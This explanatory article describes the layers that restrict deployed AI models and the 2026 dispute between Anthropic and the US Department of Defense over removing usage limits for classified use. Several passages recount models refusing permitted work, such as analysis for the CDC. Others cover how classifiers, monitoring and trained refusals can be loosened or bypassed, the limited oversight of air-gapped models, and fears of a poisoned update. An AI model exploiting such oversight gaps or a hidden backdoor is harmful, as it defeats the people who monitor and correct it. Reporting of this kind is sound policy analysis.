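# Removing an AI Model's Safety Restrictions for Classified Government Use, and Who Decides

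## What restricts a deployed model, and what a classified network changes

Large language models are programs, trained on huge collections of text, that can write, analyse documents, produce code and carry out tasks. The vendors that train and supply them, such as OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, limit what the public may do with them and what the models will produce. Governments buy the same technology and, for some of their work, want fewer limits. In the United States the dispute over those limits has centred on the Department of Defense, which the administration also calls the Department of War. The fullest public account of how such a model reaches the military is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department. American defence and intelligence agencies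 have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Department has also had Claude Gov, a government version that Anthropic makes for national security users. Some of this work happens on classified networks, which are government computer networks for secret information, cut off from the public internet and open only to people with a security clearance.

An intelligence analyst on a classified network might have the text of a notebook that soldiers captured from an armed group, with several pages describing attempts to make a nerve agent. The analyst gives the text to the model and asks how close the group had come to a working weapon. The model refuses because it learned in training to turn away requests that a would-be poisoner might send, and this one looks much like them. Someone then has to decide whether the model should answer. If it should, someone, possibly a different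 person in a different organisation, has to change the system so that it does.

In 2025, the commercial version of Claude also refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic then worked with the government and outside partners so that the agency could use the model in a way that suited its mission. Anthropic was willing to help and could see what needed fixing. On a classified network, it may be unwilling to help or unable to see the problem.

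### From the contract to the off switch

The first restriction on the analyst's request is the vendor's usage policy, a written list of what customers may and may not do with a model. Customers accept it as part of their contract. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the lawsuit, lists weapon design and surveillance without consent among the uses that the company's public policy forbids. An addendum for government customers allows them to analyse lawfully collected foreign intelligence. By January 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the terms for the Department's platform partners also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but never mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Such terms probably permit analysing a captured notebook about a nerve agent,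 but the analyst still has no answer.

A trained refusal, which is a learned tendency to decline certain kinds of request, stopped the request. It is looser than a rule because a model draws its answers from a probability distribution and may respond differently to the same prompt twice, as Anthropic explains in its complaint. The analyst might get a refusal on Monday and a partial answer on Tuesday. Changing the tendency itself requires training the model further and installing the result. Anthropic made Claude Gov in roughly this way, using feedback from national security agencies, and describes it as less prone to refuse work on classified documents, military operations or threat analysis.

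Trained refusals are part of the model itself, so when a contractor copies the model onto another machine, the refusals go with it. The new machine won't have the classifiers, logging or user accounts unless somebody sets them up there.

The next restriction is the system instructions, a text that the organisation running the application places before every conversation. It describes what the application is for, which tasks it covers and how the model should respond. An agency approved to use a model for threat assessment can have that purpose written into the instructions, and the model may then handle the notebook differently from how it would handle the same pages in a public chat window. This requires only an edit to the text, without retraining the model. But the model's training limits how much the instructions can change its behaviour, and they may not change some refusals at all.

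Even if the model would now answer, a classifier (a separate program that screens requests or answers) could still block the exchange. The commercial Claude has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful in real time and sometimes intervene. Whoever runs a classifier can loosen it for one group of customers without changing the model. Outside the military, Anthropic does this for security professionals who qualify for its Cyber Verification Program, giving them what it calls "reduced blocking classifiers".

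Account monitoring works more slowly. On an ordinary commercial service, the vendor can look across many conversations for a pattern that no single request reveals. For example, it might call a customer if an account with no obvious reason to ask about a nerve agent sent forty questions about one in a week. Claude Gov has only a reduced form of this monitoring. A limited safeguard gives prompts a risk score, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that Anthropic cannot see the scores and that the safeguard cannot intervene. If the analyst's question got a high score, only someone on the customer's side of the network could read it.

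Last is suspension. A vendor that runs its own service can close an account, and the analyst's next request then goes nowhere.

The table puts the layers together. An integrator, in the third row, is a contractor that builds a model into the customer's own systems.

| Layer | What it does | Who can change it | New training or a setting? | Record a change leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy and contract | Fixes what the customer may do | Vendor and customer, by agreement | Neither; new wording | A signed amendment, addendum or new policy text |
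| Trained refusals | Make the model decline certain requests | Whoever trains the model, in practice the vendor | New training, then installation of a new model | A new model version and its test results |
| System instructions | Describe the application's purpose and how the model should respond | Whoever runs the application: vendor, customer or integrator | A setting | Old and new versions of the text, if the operator keeps them |
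| Classifiers | Screen requests and answers, and can block them | Whoever runs the service | Usually a setting; new screening may need a retrained classifier | Configuration history and a log of blocked requests |
| Account monitoring | Looks for misuse across many requests | Whoever holds the logs | A setting | A configuration history, and a gap in the logs if monitoring stops |
| Suspension | Ends access | The vendor on its own service; the customer on its own copy | A setting, or removal of the copy | A notice to the customer and a closed account |

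The last column lists the records a careful operator would keep. On a classified network, most of those records would also be classified. The contract is a partial exception because the vendor also holds it.

### Permission and behaviour

The analyst may not get an answer because the contract or usage policy doesn't permit the request, or because training, instructions or classifiers keep the system from producing one. Monitoring and suspension are ways to enforce the contract and policy after the fact.

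Public debate often confuses contractual restrictions with technical ones. Removing a clause from a contract doesn't change the model, so it will still decline the notebook question. If an engineer switches off a classifier, a use that the contract forbids is still a breach, even if the system performs it.

A model's refusals do not always match its developer's rules. At the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the model declined work that Anthropic was happy for the agency to do. Claude Gov's terms forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limits on Department work were "purely contractual", meaning Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not directly see how the Department used the model. Claude Gov's training might have led it to decline a forbidden request,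 but if it did not, Anthropic could not have stopped the work and probably could not have learned of it.

A contractual limit can restrict use even when no software enforces it, because officials and companies that take their contracts seriously will comply. In September 2025, Semafor reported that Anthropic's limits had caused problems for private contractors that work with law enforcement and national security agencies. Those contractors were bound by terms they had accepted, rather than by a technical control that Anthropic could activate.

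The distinction also helps explain "any lawful use", the phrase at the centre of the 2026 dispute, under which the customer may use a model for whatever the law permits. Read literally, the phrase only grants permission. A department that wins this term has removed the vendor's list of forbidden uses, but its model may still refuse to discuss nerve agents. To change that, the department needs the vendor to train a different model, or it needs control of the settings around the existing one. A contract can also address the model's behaviour, for instance if the vendor promises a model that refuses less or reserves the right to run whatever safeguards it sees fit. Somebody still has to implement those terms, and the deployed system may not match them.

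GenAI.mil, the Department's unclassified platform, is an example of usage restrictions and safeguards changing separately. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, which relays Reuters reporting, reported that OpenAI's deal for the platform lifted many of the usual usage restrictions but left some safeguards in place.

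### What a classified network is

American officials mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret based on how much harm they would expect its disclosure to cause, and the government runs separate networks for the more sensitive material. The military uses these networks for tasks like mission planning and weapons targeting, according to The Decoder. GenAI.mil, by comparison, is for everyday work and serves more than three million Department employees.

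To work with classified information, a person needs a clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation, and a company needs a facility clearance. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after the Department's counterintelligence agency vetted it for 18 months. Computer services need a separate approval. In June 2025 the government authorised Claude for FedRAMP High and the Department's Impact Levels 4 and 5, the highest grades of cloud security for unclassified information, including sensitive material. The analyst's notebook would need a system authorised at a higher level.

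Vendors have mostly reached classified networks through other companies. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that his company was the first frontier AI developer on the government's classified networks. It got there through partnerships, including a 2024 arrangement with Palantir, a data-analysis contractor whose Maven Smart System the military uses, and the cloud provider Amazon Web Services. Semafor reported that officials said Claude, through Amazon's government cloud, was in some cases the only top-tier model cleared for top secret work.

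Several organisations handle a model before it reaches an analyst. The vendor trains it and hands it over. Cloud providers and the Department test it before anyone may use it in operations. An integrator connects it to maps, reports or intercepted messages and may write its system instructions. When the model refuses a request, the analyst may not know which of these organisations is responsible.

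Much of the limit on what the vendor can do comes from the system's separation from the internet, which engineers call an air gap. Without an outside connection, the vendor's staff cannot log in, and the system does not send them usage data. DevX's *Anthropic Says Pentagon-Deployed AI Immutable* notes that the same isolation and approval rules that keep intruders out can limit a vendor's ability to fix bugs or correct harmful behaviour.

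### A service the vendor runs, and a copy it hands over

Anthropic's work for the Department is the best-documented case of a vendor handing over a copy of its model. In April 2026 the company told a federal appeals court in Washington that it had no visibility into deployed models and no "kill switch" for them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had an interest in saying this, so the government's conduct in the litigation is better evidence. On 17 March 2026 Emil Michael, the Department's under secretary for research and engineering, stated in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, dropped that claim and discussed only the risk in model updates. The Department's lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not its "true concern", and the U.S. District Court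 for the Northern District of California treated Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed in its order. The law remains unsettled, because a federal appeals court ruled for the government in a parallel case in September 2026 and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Once a vendor has handed over a model, it can change the model's behaviour only through updates. Anthropic updates Claude by training a new model that completely replaces the old one, rather than by patching it like ordinary software. Before the replacement, the cloud providers and the Department run their own evaluations. They give the new model prompts that mimic real work and compare its behaviour with earlier baselines and with human responses. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these tests, and only responds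 to feedback and requests. Between updates, the model does not drift or degrade by itself.

Michael's remaining worry was that Anthropic might supply a new version it had deliberately "poisoned". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California answered that many defence technology suppliers could try to hide unwanted functions in an update, and the Department conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. These points defeat the argument against Anthropic in particular, but a poisoned update from any supplier could still go undetected because tests cover only a sample of prompts.

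The vendor and the customer share control over a model's trained refusals. Only the vendor can produce a model with different refusals, because the customer may run a copy without ever receiving the files needed to retrain it. The vendor still needs the customer's permission to put the new model on the network.

OpenAI has described a different form, in which the vendor continues to run the service. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company keeps full discretion over its "safety stack", the safeguards around the model. It runs and updates the classifiers itself, and its engineers and safety researchers with clearances stay involved. It does not put its models on edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as on a vehicle or weapon, that can run a model without a data centre. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the customer broke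 the terms. This is the vendor's own account, published the day after it reached a deal for classified work, so it is evidence of the design but little evidence of how the design works in use.

Whether a vendor can see or alter its deployed model depends on which organisation operates the service, and whether any of the vendor's staff have the clearance and access to look inside. A customer cannot tell this from the word "cloud" alone. Claude reached classified systems through Amazon's cloud, and Anthropic still could not see or alter it there.

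On a service that works as OpenAI describes, the analyst's office could report the refusal to OpenAI staff who hold clearances. If a classifier caused it, they could adjust the setting, perhaps the same day, or decide that the classifier was right. The vendor could also tighten a setting on its own initiative, so that a request that worked last week fails this week. A vendor might reasonably see the ability to make such changes as the main reason to keep the controls, even if a commander reasonably dislikes them.

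If the vendor has handed over a copy of the model, the office goes to the integrator or whoever hosts it. They can revise the instructions and any classifiers they run. If the refusal comes from training, they have to ask the vendor for a different model, and they may have to describe the problem in general terms because the vendor cannot see the prompt. The new model must then be trained, tested and installed. In the meantime, the vendor cannot tighten any restrictions either, even if the analyst's colleagues have started using the model for something the contract forbids.

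Suspension differs most. A vendor can stop a service it operates. If it has handed over a copy instead, it can end the contract and go to court, but the copy keeps running until someone on the customer's side removes it. The Department's removal of Claude gives an idea of how long that takes even when the customer wants it done. On 5 March 2026, after the Department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk (a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier's products from its systems), its chief information officer gave its components 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other vendors' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work on Palantir's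 Maven had moved months earlier.

Vincent adds that suppliers, deployment methods and security levels differ between Department workspaces. An analyst with access to two of them could submit the same notebook to both and get a refusal from both, even though the vendor's staff can change the safeguards on one and only the Department and its contractor can change them on the other.

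## Exceptions granted by the vendor, 2024 to 2025

In the first arrangement, a government customer that wanted fewer restrictions had to persuade the vendor. The version of Anthropic's public *Usage Policy* (2024) that took effect on 6 June 2024 lets the company sign contracts with certain government customers that adapt its restrictions to the customers' public mission and legal powers. The restrictions in the contract and the safeguards around the model must be adequate, "in Anthropic's judgment", to mitigate the harms the policy addresses.

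The customer's legal powers matter under this test, but they don't settle the outcome. Even if a statute plainly authorised an agency to do some kind of work, Anthropic could still decline because it thought the safeguards too weak. The clause gives no outside body a say. An agency that disagreed could negotiate further or buy from someone else.

Without an exception, the policy ruled out much of what military and intelligence agencies do. It banned weapons design, battlefield management, tracking a person's location or communications without consent, and identifying content for a government to censor. Police could use Claude for back-office work and searching for missing people, but little else. A service that reads intercepted messages tracks people's communications without consent almost by definition, so it probably needed an exception even for routine work.

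### What Anthropic opened and what it kept closed

Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, an announcement from the same year, describes the first exceptions. Selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic's examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activity early enough for diplomats to prevent it. Anthropic kept its restrictions on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations.

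A permitted use could still come close to a prohibited one. If an analyst asked about a weapon design in a notebook captured from an armed group, a good answer might explain which step the group got wrong, and that explanation would also help someone design the weapon. Anthropic announced no rule for such a case, so the company and the agency would have had to settle it between them.

Anthropic also limited the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2 under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. An exception for one model therefore might not cover a more capable successor.

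A later help page, Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), lists what the company considers in the version dated 16 March 2026: whether its models suit the proposed use, what legal authorities the agency has, how willing the agency is to keep talking with Anthropic, what safeguards exist against misuse and mistakes, and how much independent and democratic oversight the agency is under. To judge oversight, Anthropic has to assess how well legislators and regulators supervise part of their own government. Anthropic gives no weights or minimum standards for these factors and doesn't list the agencies it approved.

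The 2026 version lists domestic surveillance among the uses closed to exceptions, but the 2024 announcement did not. The addition probably changed little in the written policy, because the 2024 exceptions covered only foreign intelligence and the general ban on tracking people without consent still applied. Anthropic's wording on surveillance was already broader than OpenAI's. OpenAI restricted the "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which may allow monitoring that a law authorises, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*.

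### Claude Gov and the route to classified networks

A contractual exception for intelligence work is of limited use if the model can't run on classified systems. In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that defence and intelligence agencies could use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's AI Platform. Palantir hosted the models in an environment accredited at Impact Level 6, where systems can process data classified up to Secret, according to The Decoder. Palantir called itself the first industry partner to bring Claude to classified environments. The partners expected officials to use the model to find patterns in large amounts of data, review documents and make urgent decisions faster.

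Anthropic also sold these model families commercially, so for the first few months an analyst on Palantir's platform may well have had contractual permission for intelligence work but a model that still refused the same requests as the commercial version.

Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, about three months after the Department of Defense first had access. In *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, the company said that it limited access to people who work in classified environments. It claimed that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and better understand intelligence and defence documents, languages and dialects important to national security, and cybersecurity data. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) reported, citing a person familiar with the product, that the models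 could run in top secret environments, a level above Palantir's 2024 offering.

"Refuse less" is vague. In the announcement, Anthropic gave no refusal rates from before or after the change and didn't describe the requests it meant. The phrase could mean only that the model stopped refusing to handle documents with secrecy markings, which a commercial model might treat as leaked. It could also mean that the model would now discuss weapons and operations in detail. Anthropic's later court complaint mentions military operations and threat analysis as well as classified documents, which suggests that the change went beyond handling marked documents.

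Anthropic also said that Claude Gov went through the same rigorous safety testing as its other models. Models can get different results on the same tests, however, and Anthropic published no results with the announcement. It also didn't state Claude Gov's AI Safety Level, so readers couldn't tell whether the models met the company's own condition for exceptions. The agencies had told Anthropic what hindered their work, and Anthropic had decided how much of it to remove through training.

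### How OpenAI and Google changed their own rules

On 10 January 2024, OpenAI removed from its usage policy a ban on "military and warfare" use that had applied to every customer. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) describes the revision only as an effort to make the policies clearer and more specific to each service. Two days later, The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported the deletion. The Independent noted that OpenAI kept a rule against using its service to harm oneself or others, with developing or using weapons as an example.

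A spokesperson said OpenAI was already working with DARPA, the Department's advanced research agency, on tools to secure open source software, and that the old wording had left it unclear whether such work was allowed (Naval Technology, *OpenAI removes ban on military use of AI tools*). This is a fair reason to change the clause, but a narrow exception for cyber defence would have covered the DARPA project. OpenAI instead allowed any military work that didn't break its remaining rules. Within a week there were reports that it was developing software for the Pentagon (Fortune, *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*, 2024).

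On 16 June 2025 OpenAI (2025) gathered its public-sector work into a programme called OpenAI for Government. It offered versions of ChatGPT and, on a limited basis, "custom models for national security". OpenAI did not explain how these custom models would differ from its other models or which agencies could have them. The programme's first partner was the Department of Defense. OpenAI's examples of uses were mostly administrative, such as helping service members get health care and examining procurement data, but they also included cyber defence. All uses had to be consistent with OpenAI's usage policies.

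Those policies later became stricter again for government work. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in the version of 29 October 2025, includes national security among the areas where customers may not automate high-stakes decisions without human review. From 20 November 2026, customers also need OpenAI's review and approval for any national security, intelligence or law enforcement use. The company may grant exceptions case by case after reviewing the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. Almost three years after dropping its general ban, OpenAI had a written procedure much like the one Anthropic adopted in June 2024, in which the vendor also decides. A vendor that can relax a public rule on its own authority can also tighten it, and only a contract that fixes the terms protects the customer from that.

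Google changed its AI principles, which cover what the company itself will build and are separate from the terms its customers accept. In 2018 Google listed applications it would not design or deploy, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. It still intended to work with the military on areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

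On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its principles with three broad commitments, to innovation, responsible development and collaboration. SiliconANGLE (2025) confirmed that the section on weapons and surveillance was gone. In *Responsible AI*, Google promises instead to assess specific work by asking "whether the benefits substantially outweigh potential risks". In 2018 it had applied nearly the same test to technologies with a material risk of harm, but had ruled out whole categories of weapons and surveillance in advance. Now it applied the test to weapons and surveillance as well. The revised version still mentions international law, but as something Google's work should "stay consistent with" rather than as an item on a list of prohibitions.

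### The awards of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop military uses of their models (CDAO, 2025). The companies were to produce "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps towards a goal instead of answering one question at a time. DefenseScoop had already covered OpenAI's award in June, and reported in July that the other three companies were joining the effort.

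The ceiling is a poor guide to how much the Department paid. It committed $1,999,998 to Anthropic at the time of the award, one percent of the maximum, according to the procurement record in HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* (2025). The award was a prototype "other transaction agreement". Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* (2025) explains that the Department uses these agreements to fund research and prototypes without all the regulations that govern ordinary contracts. Because fewer standard rules applied, the terms probably depended more on what each company negotiated with the Department.

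Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Department did not specify which missions the work would support. After the announcement, xAI launched the Grok for Government product line. Its Grok chatbot had recently made racist and antisemitic comments after an update, and in one case had called itself "MechaHitler".

Anthropic said it would build prototypes by fine-tuning its models, or training them further, on the Department's data. It also presented its "strict usage policies" as one reason Claude was suitable for sensitive national security work. Six months later, the Department was demanding that vendors drop such limits.

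More detail came out in September 2026 from over 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended applications included logistics, military intelligence, automated decision-making and, in the documents' wording, "warfighting".

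All four agreements also provided for information sharing. The Department could give the companies test datasets for its own uses, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would brief the Department on how their models performed and where the technology was heading, and comment on its AI strategy. Google was also to report on how adversaries use AI and to run seminars on responsible deployment. Engineers and policy experts from each company would join officials in tabletop exercises, which are games that simulate real situations.

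Anthropic's test for exceptions requires the company to decide whether a model suits a proposed use, which it could hardly do without knowing something about the mission. It could learn this from the briefings in advance, but they would not have covered what an analyst asked Claude afterwards.

The companies were also to forecast the risks of their own future models so that the Department could avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. She said the companies' forecasts so far had little evidence behind them and focused on risks that suited the companies, such as an AI arms race. Khlaaf had already argued, in AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks*, that military and safety-critical systems have always required independent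 assessment. The forecasts are still worth having, because a vendor knows things about its next model that nobody else can. Her objection is strongest where the Department has nothing to compare them with. For Claude, at least, the Department and the cloud providers ran their own tests before installing a new version.

Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the documents show engineers working with the military to build systems "for surveillance, targeting, and killing". The published passages support her on how closely the engineers and the military worked, but are less clear about the purpose. The contracts call for refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems", and an autonomous system could be an armed drone or a supply truck. The Department added work in later versions that may clarify the purpose,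 but the government redacted the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. One unredacted passage describes models for OpenAI to deliver with "minimal refusal rates", in a document that OpenAI and the Department both call a draft.

### One vendor's judgment, out of public view

The Department had made four awards, but it did not have four models to choose from on its classified networks. Officials told Semafor that Claude was sometimes the only top-tier model cleared for top secret work. In those cases, an agency that disagreed with Anthropic about a proposed use had no comparable model to turn to. The Department addressed this in May 2026 by signing agreements with seven other companies to put their AI systems on classified networks, DW reported. A single vendor's refusal matters less if other suppliers are willing to allow the use it refused.

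Critics of military AI also disliked this dependence on vendors. In The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), Khlaaf called it "a worrying development" that private companies had the power to make decisions in warfare that are a state's responsibility, including which guardrails constrain its military. She was at least as worried about the prospect of a military model with few safeguards, so letting the Department decide would not by itself have satisfied her.

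Vendors had to approve uses they could not observe. Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the war with Iran. He said he did not know (The Intercept). Hundreds of Google employees signed a letter urging their chief executive to refuse classified work, and warned that harmful uses could occur without their knowledge (Miami Herald).

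The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* argues that Congress and the public often cannot tell how far military uses of AI comply with the laws of war, and that the Department may lack the data to check vendors' proprietary systems.

Even Anthropic's published rules were a poor guide to what it had allowed. Its help page of 16 March 2026 gives foreign intelligence analysis as the example of a use Anthropic may allow, and says the other restrictions remain, including the one on malicious cyber operations. But the district court in California recorded that by January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Department's platform partners already allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Anthropic may not consider a lawful military operation "malicious", which would explain part of the difference. A member of Congress who read only the help page could not have known that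 offensive cyber operations were allowed. The court's account of the broader terms exists because a dispute between Anthropic and the Department went to court.

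## The demand for any lawful use, January to March 2026

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy, a six-page memorandum from Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense. Hegseth wrote that the Department must use "models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, or until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

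The clause would replace the vendor's usage policy and end the vendor's power to grant or withhold exceptions. Only the law would limit the Department, and the Department's own lawyers would usually be the first to interpret it. Defense One (2026) interpreted the clause to mean that a use of AI need only meet the legal standard the Department applies to force in general, not a higher standard specific to AI.

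Hegseth also barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days. This rule concerns the model's behaviour rather than its permitted uses. He didn't mention refusals, though an official could argue that a model that won't answer isn't objective. He wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time to test what each one refuses. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

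The Department had already made the same demand of Anthropic in autumn 2025, when the two were discussing a version of Claude for the unclassified GenAI.mil platform. Officials told the company to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic, the Department later extended the demand to every existing and future deployment of Claude, including those on classified networks. The memorandum made the demand a rule for all vendors.

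### The terms for GenAI.mil

Google and xAI accepted the clause first. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the two companies also removed some restrictions in the models themselves. OpenAI spent months considering whether its employees would accept a military deployment, and announced on 9 February that it would join.

Accounts of what OpenAI gave up differ. Jeans and Seetharaman of Reuters reported that it lifted many restrictions but not all safeguards. Albergotti wrote that the military would get the same ChatGPT as everyone else, with the standard guardrails, and that it might still refuse some prompts. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) described a "custom version" with safeguards in the model and the platform, "supporting all lawful uses". These accounts are mostly compatible if OpenAI dropped rules from the contract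 but left the model's training largely unchanged, since a custom product can run the same model as the public one. Military users couldn't try it until August 2026, when ChatGPT reached the platform under the name ChatGPT Mil, as Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reported.

The vendors probably gave up little by making this concession for unclassified work. A source told Axios that people would use the tools to make PowerPoint slides faster, not to develop autonomous weapons (*Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*).

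On 10 February, Under Secretary Emil Michael told technology executives at the White House that the military wanted their models on classified networks too. According to Jeans and Seetharaman, the Department wanted them without many of the standard restrictions. OpenAI said that its agreement covered only unclassified use and that any other use would require a new or modified agreement. Officials insisted on the same clause at every level of secrecy. One official told Axios that a vendor had already agreed to it, and another source identified the vendor as xAI, which did not respond to requests for comment. Google declined to comment. Anthropic, the only vendor already on the classified networks, would not agree to the clause.

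### What Anthropic refused and what it accepted

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei for the company and Michael for the Department exchanged emails and draft contract language between 4 December 2025 and 4 March 2026 about the two restrictions Anthropic wanted to keep, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

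Amodei objected to some surveillance that the law allows. In his public statement of 26 February, he pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI can assemble this scattered data into a picture of each person's life across a whole population. Anthropic's exception would have prohibited such surveillance, which "any lawful use" would have permitted. Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work.

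His objection to weapons was narrower and applied only to fully autonomous ones, which he defined as weapons that select and engage targets without any human involvement. He accepted partially autonomous weapons, such as those in use in Ukraine, and thought that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. But he considered current models too unreliable for them. Anthropic offered to work with the Department to make the models more reliable, and he said the Department had not accepted. Better models could remove much of this objection, but they would strengthen his objection to surveillance unless Congress changed the law.

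According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Department's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on 26 February that it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, and simply wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes". If so, the exceptions would have restricted it little in the short run, provided that both sides agreed on what they covered.

In Axios's *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior official said that there was a considerable grey area and that negotiating individual uses with Anthropic was unworkable. Suppose an analyst searches commercial phone-location data for the contacts of a foreign spy. The search might cover millions of Americans. The analyst could call this counterintelligence, which Anthropic accepted, while the company could call it mass domestic surveillance.

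Michael later declared that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered it an offer to permit exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operational decisions beyond the usage policies. A commander could reasonably dislike having to call a company during an operation, even if the offer seemed flexible to a vendor.

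Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier if it found the two exceptions unacceptable. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that the last contract language the Department sent him "made virtually no progress" on either exception.

### The raid in Venezuela

While these talks continued, the press reported that the military had used Claude in combat, during the 3 January raid on Venezuela in which American special operations forces captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. On 13 February the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the forces had used Claude through Palantir's platform. Reuters relayed the report in *US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) but could not immediately verify it. Axios cited two sources for the same claim in *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic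 feud* (2026). Anthropic would not comment on whether Claude was used in any particular mission, according to Straight Arrow News' *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*.

The senior official told Axios that after the raid an Anthropic executive asked a Palantir executive whether Claude had been part of it, in a way that implied disapproval because "people were shot". An Anthropic spokesperson denied this, saying the company had not discussed specific operations with the Department, or with industry partners outside routine technical conversations. Scientific American reported a narrower denial, in which Anthropic disputed only that the question was meant to signal disapproval. Both denials could be true if the question came up in a routine technical conversation.

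Michael later cited such an episode as one reason for treating Anthropic as a risk. In his memorandum of 2 March he wrote that its leaders had questioned a use of their technology during active military operations. In his court declaration he attributed the remark to an unnamed executive speaking to a software vendor. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California does not name the operation, though the details match the reports about Venezuela. The court found nothing in the record showing whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the task, the legality or morality of the operation, or something else. Michael identified no step Anthropic took to stop the use, and Amodei had confirmed before the government acted that the company had no objection.

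Michael himself said the existing terms "clearly permitted" the use, so Anthropic's limits did not hinder the military even if the official's version is right. If Anthropic could not see how its model was being used, it had few ways to learn about such a use except to ask a contractor. Sources gave Axios conflicting accounts at the time of how much Anthropic could see.

### The ultimatum and the Defense Production Act

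On 16 February a senior official told Axios that Hegseth was "close" to cutting ties with Anthropic and designating it a supply chain risk (*Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*). The official added that "we are going to make sure they pay a price". Losing the Department's contract would have cost Anthropic little, since the contract was worth at most $200 million and the company had $14 billion in annual revenue. The designation could have cost it far more, because companies that do business with the military would have had to certify that they did not use Claude in their own work. Anthropic had recently said that eight of the ten biggest American companies used Claude.

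Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's undisputed account in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said that the Department had many other vendors, and that they "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until about 5 p.m. on Friday, 27 February, to accept "all lawful uses". If the company refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Department, the Department's partners or any other agency, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

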